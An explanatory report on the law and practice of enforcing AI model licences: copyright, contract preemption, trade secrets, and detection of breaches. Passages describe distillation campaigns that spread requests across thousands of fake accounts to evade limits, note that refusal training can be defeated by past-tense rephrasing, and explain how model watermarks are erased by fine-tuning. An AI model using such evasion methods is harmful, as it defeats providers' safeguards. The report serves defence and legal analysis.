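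**Other people's rights.** Even if the provider owns no rights in the weights, someone else may. If a model has memorised a novel, the weights may count as a copy of it, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that downloading them to a company server could then also be an infringement. European courts disagree about whether weights count as copies. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes the English High Court's ruling that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Within days, a Munich court took the opposite view of memorised works, according to The Decoder. Conventus Law reports that in July 2026 a Munich court again treated memorisation as copying, this time of songs in the music generator Suno. A recipient that will keep weights in Germany should ask the provider to cover such claims.

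English law may give a provider a stronger copyright claim to model weights than American law does. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A developer clearly makes the arrangements for a training run, but it would still have to persuade a court that a file of weights is an original literary work. The government also consulted in 2024 on abolishing the rule.

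The EU also has a database right, which protects investment and doesn't require creativity, but model weights probably don't qualify. A database has to consist of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's highest court has also held, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that only money spent collecting, checking or presenting data counts, not money spent creating it. American companies generally can't claim the right. Mistral, which is French, would have a stronger claim over a training dataset than over a model.

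### Conditions and covenants

A provider that owns a copyright must still show that the recipient broke a condition of the licence and not merely a covenant. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a company copied free software for model railways without giving the required credit. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users followed its terms. The Federal Circuit held that those terms were conditions, so copying without following them could infringe the copyright.

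However a clause is worded, breaking it infringes copyright only if the conduct infringes one of the exclusive rights that copyright gives, such as copying or distribution. MDY v. Blizzard (2010) concerned bots that played World of Warcraft for their owners, which Blizzard's terms forbade. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban was only a covenant, because using a bot doesn't infringe any of those rights. A computer does copy a game into memory whenever it runs, but the court reasoned that if this were enough, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

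Much the same argument applies to someone who uses BLOOM to harass people. Running the model copies the weights into memory, but the harassment has nothing to do with copying. BigCode's wording makes compliance a condition of the licence, but under MDY that probably wouldn't turn harassment into infringement. That wording should work better for a flow-down clause, because a recipient who distributes a model without its restrictions breaks the clause by distributing it, and copyright covers distribution.

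None of this helps a provider that has no copyright. The programmer in Jacobsen had written the code.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law displaces state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts usually ask whether the state claim requires an extra element, such as a broken promise of secrecy, that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying.

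ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) is the best precedent for providers. ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc, and the licence for its cheap edition banned commercial use. Zeidenberg bought that edition and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway, because a contract affects only the people who make it, while copyright affects everyone. A non-commercial model licence would produce almost exactly the same dispute, with weights in place of listings. In 2017, the law professor Guy Rub counted the Fifth, Seventh, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits as generally following this approach.

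The Second Circuit is less willing to enforce terms that restrict copying. In ML Genius v. Google (2022), a website that transcribed song lyrics but didn't own them claimed that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. The court held that copyright law displaced the contract claim, because Genius was trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley see distillation as nearly the same situation, since an AI company that owns no copyright in its model's answers also wants to decide who may reuse them.

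Henderson and Lemley's preemption argument depends on weights and outputs being unprotected by copyright but still within its general subject matter, because the Copyright Act preempts only state claims within that subject matter. Courts have accepted that collections of facts fit this description, but it's less certain that weights do, since they hardly resemble a book or even an ordinary program. If a court saw weights as a pure process, it might follow Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group (2004), in which the Eleventh Circuit allowed a claim over ideas to proceed. Henderson and Lemley consider Dunlap an outlier, but they acknowledge that no court has decided whether machine-made literary works fall within copyright's subject matter. A court could therefore reject a provider's claim of copyright ownership and, for much the same reason, find that its contract claim isn't preempted.

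A court would then consider a second kind of preemption, which applies if enforcing the contract would frustrate the purposes of copyright law. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. Judge William Alsup held that X couldn't use its terms to stop this, because X didn't own its users' posts, its terms would have overridden fair use, and it was trying to restrict material that Congress had left free. Rub welcomed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, while Skadden (2024) called it arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

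Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic is an awkward test for AI companies because one of them is resisting a contract claim. Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude, with claims including breach of contract. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic told a federal court Reddit had "artfully" disguised a copyright claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that the court disagreed and sent the case back to state court in March 2026.

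The reasoning is less helpful to model providers than the result. According to Crowell & Moring, the court found that Reddit was defending its users' privacy when it claimed that Anthropic had interfered with its contracts. Weights have no users whose privacy a provider can defend, although a provider enforcing a ban on malware could point to public safety. Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court in June, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). The two sides argued the issue for nearly two hours on August 12, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

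If Anthropic wins with its argument that terms of use can't stop a company from training on public posts, anyone it later sues for distilling Claude (training a rival model on Claude's answers) can quote that argument back to it. Henderson and Lemley predicted that this problem would discourage AI companies from suing. They have a strong point, because it is hard for a company to defend both positions in court.

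Bans on training competing models are the easiest for a defendant to attack, because they restrict the reuse of material the provider probably doesn't own. Restrictions on harmful uses are harder to attack. If OpenAI sued a group for using ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign, it could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business, and that copying the text is incidental. A court is therefore more likely to enforce a precise ban on impersonating real people than a vague ban on harmful content.

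Non-commercial clauses fall between the clauses most and least likely to be enforced, and a drafter can improve their chances by naming a price for commercial use. Courts rarely find that copyright law displaces a promise to pay, so a licence that charges, for example, $50,000 a year for commercial use is easier to defend than one that forbids it, provided the provider is willing to sell.

**Signed agreements.** Judge Alsup distinguished X's standard terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", a description that fits most evaluation agreements and nearly all deals with cloud companies. Copyright law can still displace claims under a signed contract in some courts, as the Second Circuit held for a negotiated equipment contract in Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering (2019). The provider should therefore choose its courts carefully, and Chicago looks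 better than New York. It should also build the contract around secrecy, security and permitted users rather than rely on a bare promise not to copy.

European law is much more favourable to the provider than American law. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU's highest court considered a travel website that had taken flight data in breach of Ryanair's terms. It held that the Database Directive doesn't limit what a contract can forbid if neither copyright nor the database right protects the data. A European provider can therefore be freer to restrict its customers if it has neither right in its weights. Calling the weights a computer program could weaken the provider's position, since the EU's software rules let lawful users observe and test a program whatever the contract says. English law has no general doctrine like American copyright preemption.

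### People who never agreed

If a laboratory signs an agreement and then gives the weights to a start-up that posts them online, the provider can sue the laboratory for breach of contract. It may also have a claim against the start-up for encouraging the breach, if the start-up knew about the agreement. But the provider has no contract with the thousands of people who then download the file. Copyright would give it a claim against them, which is why the lack of copyright protection matters so much for open-weight models.

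The same gap makes a ban on distillation easy to evade. A customer can publish a large collection of a model's answers, and a company that has never opened an account can train on it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the provider would have a claim against that company, and the customer may not be worth suing.

Even if every recipient obeys a flow-down clause, the provider isn't a party to the later agreements. The Software Freedom Conservancy's suit against the television maker Vizio suggests how a provider might still enforce them. The Conservancy didn't write the open-source code in Vizio's products, but it sued for release of the source code on a contract claim alone. According to *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024), Vizio tried and failed to move the case to federal court as a copyright matter. A provider can make its position clearer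 by requiring every later agreement to name it as someone entitled to enforce the restrictions. English law expressly allows this under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. But the method fails once anyone passes on the file without an agreement.

### Weights as trade secrets

A provider that keeps its weights secret may not need copyright. US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This can include customer lists. It can also include model weights, since the law doesn't require a human author.

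Trade secret law also reaches some third parties who never signed the contract. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the provider can sue a person who acquires or uses a secret and knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. A company that bought a frontier developer's unreleased weights from an anonymous seller would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know. Trade secret protection is the largest gap in Henderson and Lemley's argument as applied to private agreements, although they recognise that trade secret claims have survived preemption.

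The contract helps to prove that the weights are a trade secret. A confidentiality clause, a list of authorised users and access logs are all evidence of reasonable steps to keep them secret. Meta would have struggled to show this for the first LLaMA model, because its licence imposed no duty of secrecy. Once weights have been on a public torrent for months, they are no longer a trade secret, even if the original leaker is still liable.

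**Distillation and reverse engineering.** It is much less clear whether trade secret law covers someone who learns from a model's answers. The 2016 Act permits reverse engineering, which normally means studying a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works. Several experts laughed when Hrdy asked at a 2023 conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, but by 2025 companies were litigating the question in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (Hrdy 2025).

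Providers can argue that their terms forbid distillation. Hrdy warns in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that courts may treat distillation as acquiring a secret by "improper means", especially if the terms prohibit it. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points to *Compulife v. Newman*, an Eleventh Circuit case in which a competitor's bot gathered millions of insurance quotes, far more than a person could collect by hand, although anyone could have looked up each one. Anthropic could compare this with the 16 million exchanges it attributed to the three Chinese companies. The fake accounts would also help Anthropic's case, since the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

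Hrdy replies that a standard-form ban shouldn't turn lawful reverse engineering into theft. As the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law summarises this view, the federal Act overrides state law that would do so. This is persuasive for an ordinary customer who pays for an account and studies the answers, but less so for one who lies about who they are. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) leaves open whether prompts that trick a model into revealing hidden information are improper or just another form of reverse engineering.

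EU law gives a contract more weight here. The Trade Secrets Directive generally lets people take apart a product they lawfully hold, unless they have a valid duty not to. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) discusses the Directive alongside contract law as a possible response to distillation.

AI may also make secrets harder to keep. Mandel and colleagues argue that the law allowed reverse engineering partly because it was slow and expensive. On one benchmark, GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks, and four months later GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program. Such agents threaten the software around a hosted model more than its weights, because nobody can recover billions of exact numbers from the model's answers alone. But a rival doesn't need the exact numbers if distillation gives it a model that works nearly as well.

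### Circumvention and computer misuse

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley think this ban does little for AI providers. People can get freely downloadable weights without breaking a lock. Training a model to refuse requests is also a weak lock, since rephrasing a question in the past tense can defeat it. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the view that getting past such safeguards isn't circumvention under the Act.

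Website owners have done better with this law recently. In August 2026, a New York judge let Reddit pursue a circumvention claim against Perplexity and the data company SerpApi but dismissed its unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). Video makers won a similar early ruling against ByteDance, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* raises the possibility that circumvention rules are replacing older computer misuse claims. But posts and videos have human authors, so these cases don't solve the provider's problem with weights. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the provider has a better argument if the customer also breaks the encryption around the provider's ordinary software.

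The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes unauthorised access to computers. Courts once applied it to people who had only broken a website's terms, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren v. United States (2021), holding that a person who is allowed to open a file doesn't violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Ninth Circuit also read the Act narrowly in its ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent, which overturned an order that McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to AI agents.

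The Act still covers someone who breaks into a server to steal weights. It may also cover an approved researcher who gets into a folder their account doesn't permit them to open. On a supervised system, a provider should therefore set limits through account permissions as well as in the contract.

### Competition and public policy

A court can refuse to enforce a clause that the parties plainly agreed to. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on developing competing models especially vulnerable to challenge. Agreements between rivals not to compete are suspect under competition law, and the companies' bans usually have no time limit. A provider that relied on copyright would also have to contend with Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), in which an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years.

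California, where many AI companies are based, has a statute against non-compete agreements. In Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that courts should judge restraints between businesses by whether they harm competition more than they help it. Henderson and Lemley cite the statute as voiding all non-competes, which overstates the risk for contracts between companies. A provider could defend a two-year ban on training a general-purpose chatbot with confidential weights as a condition of access to them, but it would have a much harder time defending a permanent ban on "competing" for everyone who opens an account. English courts similarly ask whether a restraint is reasonable and no wider than necessary.

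Confidentiality clauses have limits too. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Agreements with employees and individual contractors should mention this protection, because a company that omits it loses some remedies against them. Agreements with evaluators should mention it as well, so that evaluators know whether they can report to a regulator.

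### The clauses rated

These ratings are judgements about US law for clearly written clauses. "Good" means a court would probably enforce the clause, "fair" that the case could go either way, and "poor" that the provider would probably lose or have nobody to sue. The third column assumes the recipient clicked to accept the licence. For a public download, every clause is poor against someone who never agreed to it.

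| Clause | Signed agreement | Public download | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Good | Poor | Trade secret law supports the promise while the weights are secret, but publication ends the secrecy |
| No redistribution | Good if the weights are confidential, otherwise fair | Fair in courts that follow ProCD, poor in New York | A duty of secrecy differs from copyright, but a bare ban on copying looks much like it |
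| Non-commercial use | Good | Fair | ProCD enforced a similar clause, while X Corp. and Genius point the other way |
| Behavioural use | Good if specific | Fair if specific, poor if vague | A ban on a harmful act has little to do with copying |
| No competing models | Fair if narrow and short | Poor | Both preemption and competition law threaten it |
| Flow-down | Good against the signer | Fair against the person who clicked | The next recipient still has to agree, and one break in the chain frees everyone after it |
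| Audit | Good | Poor | A promise to open records has no equivalent in copyright, but the provider of a public download seldom knows whom to inspect |
| Deletion | Good | Fair if the licence can end, poor if it is irrevocable | Deletion is a normal duty in confidentiality agreements, and harder to justify once anyone can download the file again |

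## How breaches are detected

A provider can't enforce a clause if it never learns of the breach. It can search its own logs when people use the model through an API, but when the weights are on someone else's machine, it depends largely on what other people publish, notice or admit.

### What an API provider can see

An API provider can log the text, time and internet address of each request, and how the customer paid. It can also check identities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs that they are reselling Claude or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But people also open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A log therefore identifies an account, but not necessarily the person using it.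 A university should ask for a term that requires the provider, before terminating the contract, to give the university a chance to show that someone stole its key.

Per-account request limits catch only offenders who don't spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic reports that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which looks like light personal use.

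The prompts in a distillation campaign can look harmless one at a time. A typical one asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which looks ordinary unless hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Providers therefore look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts attributed to DeepSeek that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

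Connecting the accounts to a company takes more evidence. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

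The same methods can flag honest researchers, because they also send thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill when they run a benchmark. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes, which fraudsters often exploit. A group planning a large experiment should tell the provider beforehand which accounts it will use and roughly how many requests it will send.

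Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers and so can't search them later for breaches. Anthropic lists abuse of these arrangements among the ways researchers linked to adversarial states evade its controls. A provider that agrees not to store the text should at least keep the times, volumes and addresses, which reveal much less about the customer's work and are often enough to link accounts.

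### The distillation campaigns against Claude

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 were small compared with what it reported later. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The second figure is about five times the first for an overlapping period, so either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic missed much of it at first.

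The September report names seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved some for training |
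| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers who used certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean up the results |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Resold access to Claude through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges |
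| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude |

Usage logs show that someone collected answers, but not normally that anyone trained a model on them. Anthropic could sometimes find evidence of the training itself because the companies also used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

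The companies have said little in reply. None of the three accused in February had responded by the time TechInformed published its report. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that in September Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't answer an enquiry that Bloomberg sent outside office hours. In June, Alibaba hadn't responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation, which is true but doesn't address the fake accounts.

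In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. The timing doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can fine-tune a nearly finished model in days and Anthropic had briefly offered Fable 5 in June. But several AI experts complained that the officials had given no evidence.

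Three US security agencies repeated the claim about Fable 5 in a joint advisory on September 8, according to Caixin Global (2026). Anthropic's report, released two days later, describes Moonshot using mostly Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models, and doesn't connect Moonshot with Fable. Anthropic's details make it likely that Moonshot distilled Claude, but the public evidence about Fable 5 and K3 is thin.

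Outsiders can't properly check these attributions because Anthropic hasn't published the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. It says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, which gives the attributions some support. Before banning the accounts, a provider that might go to court should preserve the original records so that an independent expert can examine them.

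### Supervised sites and hosted copies

On a supervised site, the provider owns the machines and can record which files each visitor opens, which commands they run and what they send out. The records should go straight to a system that visitors can't edit.

A limit on exports still protects the weights if a thief compresses them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink a 240-gigabyte model to about 60 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. If the whole site could export only one gigabyte a day, the thief would still need two months to smuggle the model out. The limit does not protect smaller secrets, such as a description of the model's architecture, which a visitor can remember.

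When a copy of the model is hosted on a machine that someone else owns, the provider can use confidential computing to withhold the decryption key until the machine passes a remote check of its software. A failed check is a sign that someone has changed the software. The check does not show what users are asking the model, and someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to defeat the protection.

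A machine with no outside connection can't send its logs to the provider, so somebody has to collect them. The contract should set a schedule for this, perhaps monthly, and require the host to explain any gaps. If the customer's prompts are secret, the machine can leave them out and export a record of software changes, failed logins and total use. Such a record would help the provider detect copying or tampering, but not a forbidden use.

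### Marking individual copies

Google marks each AlphaFold 3 file with an identifier, but a provider can also put the mark in the model's behaviour. For example, it can train each recipient's copy to answer a secret phrase in an unusual way. If laboratory A's copy answers a nonsense phrase with "heron" and laboratory B's answers it with "otter", the provider can enter the phrase into a leaked model and see which laboratory's word it returns, even if the model is behind someone else's API.

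But further training can erase the mark. *EverTracer* (2025) tested two existing marking methods on models fine-tuned with between 6,000 and 52,000 examples, a modest amount. One method's detection rate fell close to zero. The other's rate held up better on some models but dropped to 0% on marked versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports much better results for a newer method, which generates weight changes that carry the mark. The study fine-tuned ten successfully marked copies of each model. Nearly all the marks survived in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, while a model with half a billion was slightly more vulnerable. These results are encouraging, but the samples and models were small, so a provider should fine-tune a marked copy of its own model and test the mark before relying on it.

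Two recipients may also be able to remove both of their marks by comparing their files, which shows exactly which numbers differ. Fine-tuning tests don't measure this weakness. Even an intact mark can't show whether the recipient gave the file away or an intruder stole it.

### Tracing a model's descendants

A provider that hasn't marked its weights can still look for features that a model acquired in training and that its descendants tend to keep. Researchers call these features a fingerprint. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the way a model internally represents refusal. The method works roughly as follows:

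1. Give the original model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.
2. Record the model's activations for each request, and average them separately for the two sets.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a long list of numbers, the "refusal vector", which gives the direction in which the model's internal state shifts when it meets a request it should refuse.
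4. Do the same with the suspect model.
5. Compare the directions of the two vectors, *a* and *b*, with the formula cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). A score of 1 means that they point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated.

To search many model families, the researchers compress each vector into a string of ones and zeros called a SimHash. For each of a set of random directions, they write a one if the vector points towards it and a zero if it points away. If the angle between two vectors is θ degrees, about 1 − θ/180 of the digits in their SimHashes should match. Unrelated vectors are close to 90 degrees apart, so about half of their digits match.

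The method works because each training run starts from different random numbers. Two companies can train models to refuse the same requests, but the models will almost certainly represent refusal along different directions. A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's direction and usually stays close to it.

The method identified the correct family for all 76 modified models tested, which came from six families and included fine-tuned, compressed and merged models. Compressed models were the easiest to identify and merged models the hardest. Among eight models trained independently, the average similarity between pairs was below 0.01.

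These results are very good, but they don't justify a provider telling a court that the error rate is zero. With no mistakes in 76 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The correct family was also always among the six candidates, whereas a real suspect model may descend from none of them. Fine-tuning a stolen model to stop refusing would probably weaken the fingerprint, which depends on refusal.

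Comparing the weights directly avoids that last problem, but heavy retraining makes the comparison less clear. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarity scores for models built on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The score was 0.998 after 5 million tokens (fragments of text) of further training, 0.94 after 13 billion, and 0.53 after 500 billion. Few thieves would pay for 500 billion tokens of training just to hide where a model came from. Even 0.53 could be strong evidence if unrelated models score near zero, so an investigator needs to know what they usually score before drawing a conclusion.

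Both of these methods require access to the suspect model's internals. If the model is available only through an API, the provider has to rely on its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which searches for prompts that make the original model and its descendants consistently prefer particular words. In tests on five base models and about 700 variants, LLMPrint had high detection rates and almost no false alarms.

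Small models are harder to trace. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares statistical patterns in the weights, but doesn't guarantee results for models with fewer than one billion parameters, which include many scientific models. These models have too few parameters for a reliable comparison.

A fingerprint match is good evidence that one model descends from another, but investigators still have to find out whether the developer had permission. A match can't identify the leaker, because every unmarked copy of the original has the same fingerprint, and it doesn't show how anyone uses the model. A distilled model may not match, since it can copy another model's abilities without inheriting its weights.

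### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own frontier-level model, without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed it and found the model's internal name, which BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* gives as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning.

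Moonshot's staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into fragments, and found it identical to Kimi's. This was weaker evidence than the name, because anyone can reuse a published tokenizer. Cursor settled the matter by confirming that it had started from Kimi. It said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

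Kimi K2.5's licence, like Kimi K2's, requires high-revenue products to display the model's name. cozypet points out in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* that this requirement also covers derivatives. Cursor announced over $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, so it was almost certainly above the threshold of $20 million a month. If the public licence was Cursor's only permission, omitting the name was probably a breach.

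But Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Moonshot's Kimi account later said the use was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Moonshot can give a paying partner different terms, and the terms of this partnership aren't public. So there was probably no breach, even though Moonshot's staff had publicly questioned Cursor's compliance. A provider should check its own sales contracts before it accuses anyone. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch announcement should have mentioned Kimi.

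### Llama in Chinese military research

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama to gather military intelligence and support operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. Reuters found the paper and reported on it that November (via The Japan Times, 2024). Meta said that military use broke its terms, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

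The ChatBIT researchers named the model they used and explained what they did with it, so nobody needed a fingerprint to identify it. If they had not disclosed this, Meta would probably never have known. The paper doesn't establish whether the army ever used ChatBIT. The first LLaMA had leaked, so researchers working with that version might not have accepted Meta's licence.

Outsiders can detect copying and missing attribution if the resulting model or product is public. They usually can't detect a forbidden use on a private machine unless someone involved reveals it. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that people are following a behavioural-use clause. McDuff and colleagues suggest better public channels for reporting violations. These would help with products like Composer 2, which any user can investigate, but much less with a model that only a few colleagues can see.

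### Audits and self-reports

To detect breaches in private use, the provider needs a contractual right to audit the customer's systems. Software companies have long audited customers to count installations, often with weeks of notice. That much notice is reasonable for an office program installed on 5,000 computers, but someone can delete an illicit copy of model weights in a minute. For sensitive weights, two working days' notice is more sensible, with a duty to preserve logs from the moment the notice arrives.

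An auditor can start by comparing the recipient's list of copies with the files on its machines. A hash, a short code computed from a file, identifies exact copies even if somebody has renamed them. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the auditor also needs a fingerprinting tool to find altered versions. These checks cannot find a copy kept elsewhere, such as on a drive at someone's home.

Computing records are a better guide to how a laboratory has used the model than its own reports. If a laboratory reports two small experiments but its cluster spent 5,000 hours running the model, it should have to explain the difference. The provider can ask for that explanation without reading every prompt. A university will still worry about exposing patient data or companies' secrets, so it will usually accept an independent auditor bound by confidentiality more readily than the provider's own staff. The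 auditor can report only the breaches to the provider.

Audits happen too rarely to replace self-reporting. Recipients are more likely to report breaches, as they do to NIH, if the provider agrees not to terminate the contract over an honest accident that they report on time and fix. The recipient should also send the provider a yearly statement, signed by a named IT official, that lists every copy of the weights, where it is and who can open it. People can lie in the statement, but preparing it forces somebody to look for forgotten copies.

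## What a provider can do after a breach

A provider that finds a breach usually starts with steps it can take by itself and goes to court last, if at all. The early steps are quick and cheap, but most work only if the recipient cooperates or the model still runs on the provider's servers.

### Suspension and time to fix the breach

An API provider can suspend a customer in minutes without going to court. Henderson and Lemley point out that this makes terms for closed models fairly enforceable in practice, even if a court would reject them. But a banned customer can come back under another name.

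A customer who returns after being cut off may be in a worse legal position. Breaking terms of service doesn't normally violate the CFAA, but *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that using false accounts or proxies to get round a cut-off could. Variant's *License to Distill* agrees, although Variant is an investment firm that favours distillation as a check on the largest developers. It adds that the provider must have clearly revoked that party's access and must show at least $5,000 of "loss". Courts disagree about whether the cost of an investigation counts towards that amount. A provider should therefore write to the company behind the accounts, withdraw all permission from it and its affiliates, and record the hours its staff spend on the case.

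If the recipient has its own copy of the weights, suspending access only means sending a written request to stop using them. The exception is a hosted copy that needs a decryption key from the provider each time it starts, because the provider can prevent a restart by withholding the key.

A notice-and-cure clause gives the recipient a fixed time to correct a breach before the provider can terminate the agreement. ConductAtlas notes that Meta's Llama 3 licence doesn't specify a cure period, so a company could in theory have to withdraw a working product over a missing attribution notice. Thirty days is reasonable for missing attribution notices and late reports. There should be no cure period for giving the weights to an outsider, because the recipient can't undo that.

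### Deletion certificates

A deletion certificate is a signed statement that the recipient has destroyed its copies. One that reads "we have deleted the model" isn't worth much, since the person signing may have thought only of the main file. The contract should attach a form that asks for:

- the hash and location of every copy, including backups and laptops
- every fine-tuned, compressed or distilled version
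- who deleted each one, and when
- anyone else who received a copy
- anything the recipient has kept, and why

The IT official who ran the search should sign the deletion form, along with someone who can bind the institution. Many backup systems overwrite old files on a schedule, so the form may need a second date for when the last backup expires.

If the provider demands deletion too early, the recipient can destroy the evidence of who copied the weights. The provider should first ask the recipient to stop using the model and preserve its logs, then have an independent examiner record what is on the recipient's machines.

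Someone who signs a certificate of deletion in good faith can still miss a copy, and no signer can delete files that others have already downloaded. Signing a false certificate increases the signer's legal risk, because it may support a fraud claim, which is often easier to pursue than an argument about what a licence meant.

### Takedown requests

After the LLaMA leak, Meta used takedown notices to remove copies and download links. A notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act must be based on a copyright, and a sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the resulting losses. A provider whose lawyers doubt that copyright covers weights would be safer asking the hosting site to remove them under its own rules.

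A single takedown notice can remove many copies. Meta's (2023) notice to GitHub about the LLaMA download script took down a network of 403 repositories, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed as much as the original. But someone disputed the claim in a counter-notice dated March 31, eleven days after Meta's notice. The law generally requires a site to restore disputed material within 10 to 14 business days of a counter-notice unless the complainant sues. A provider that isn't prepared to argue in court that it owns copyright in its weights may therefore keep the material down for only a few weeks, and if it sues and loses, its later notices will be much less persuasive.

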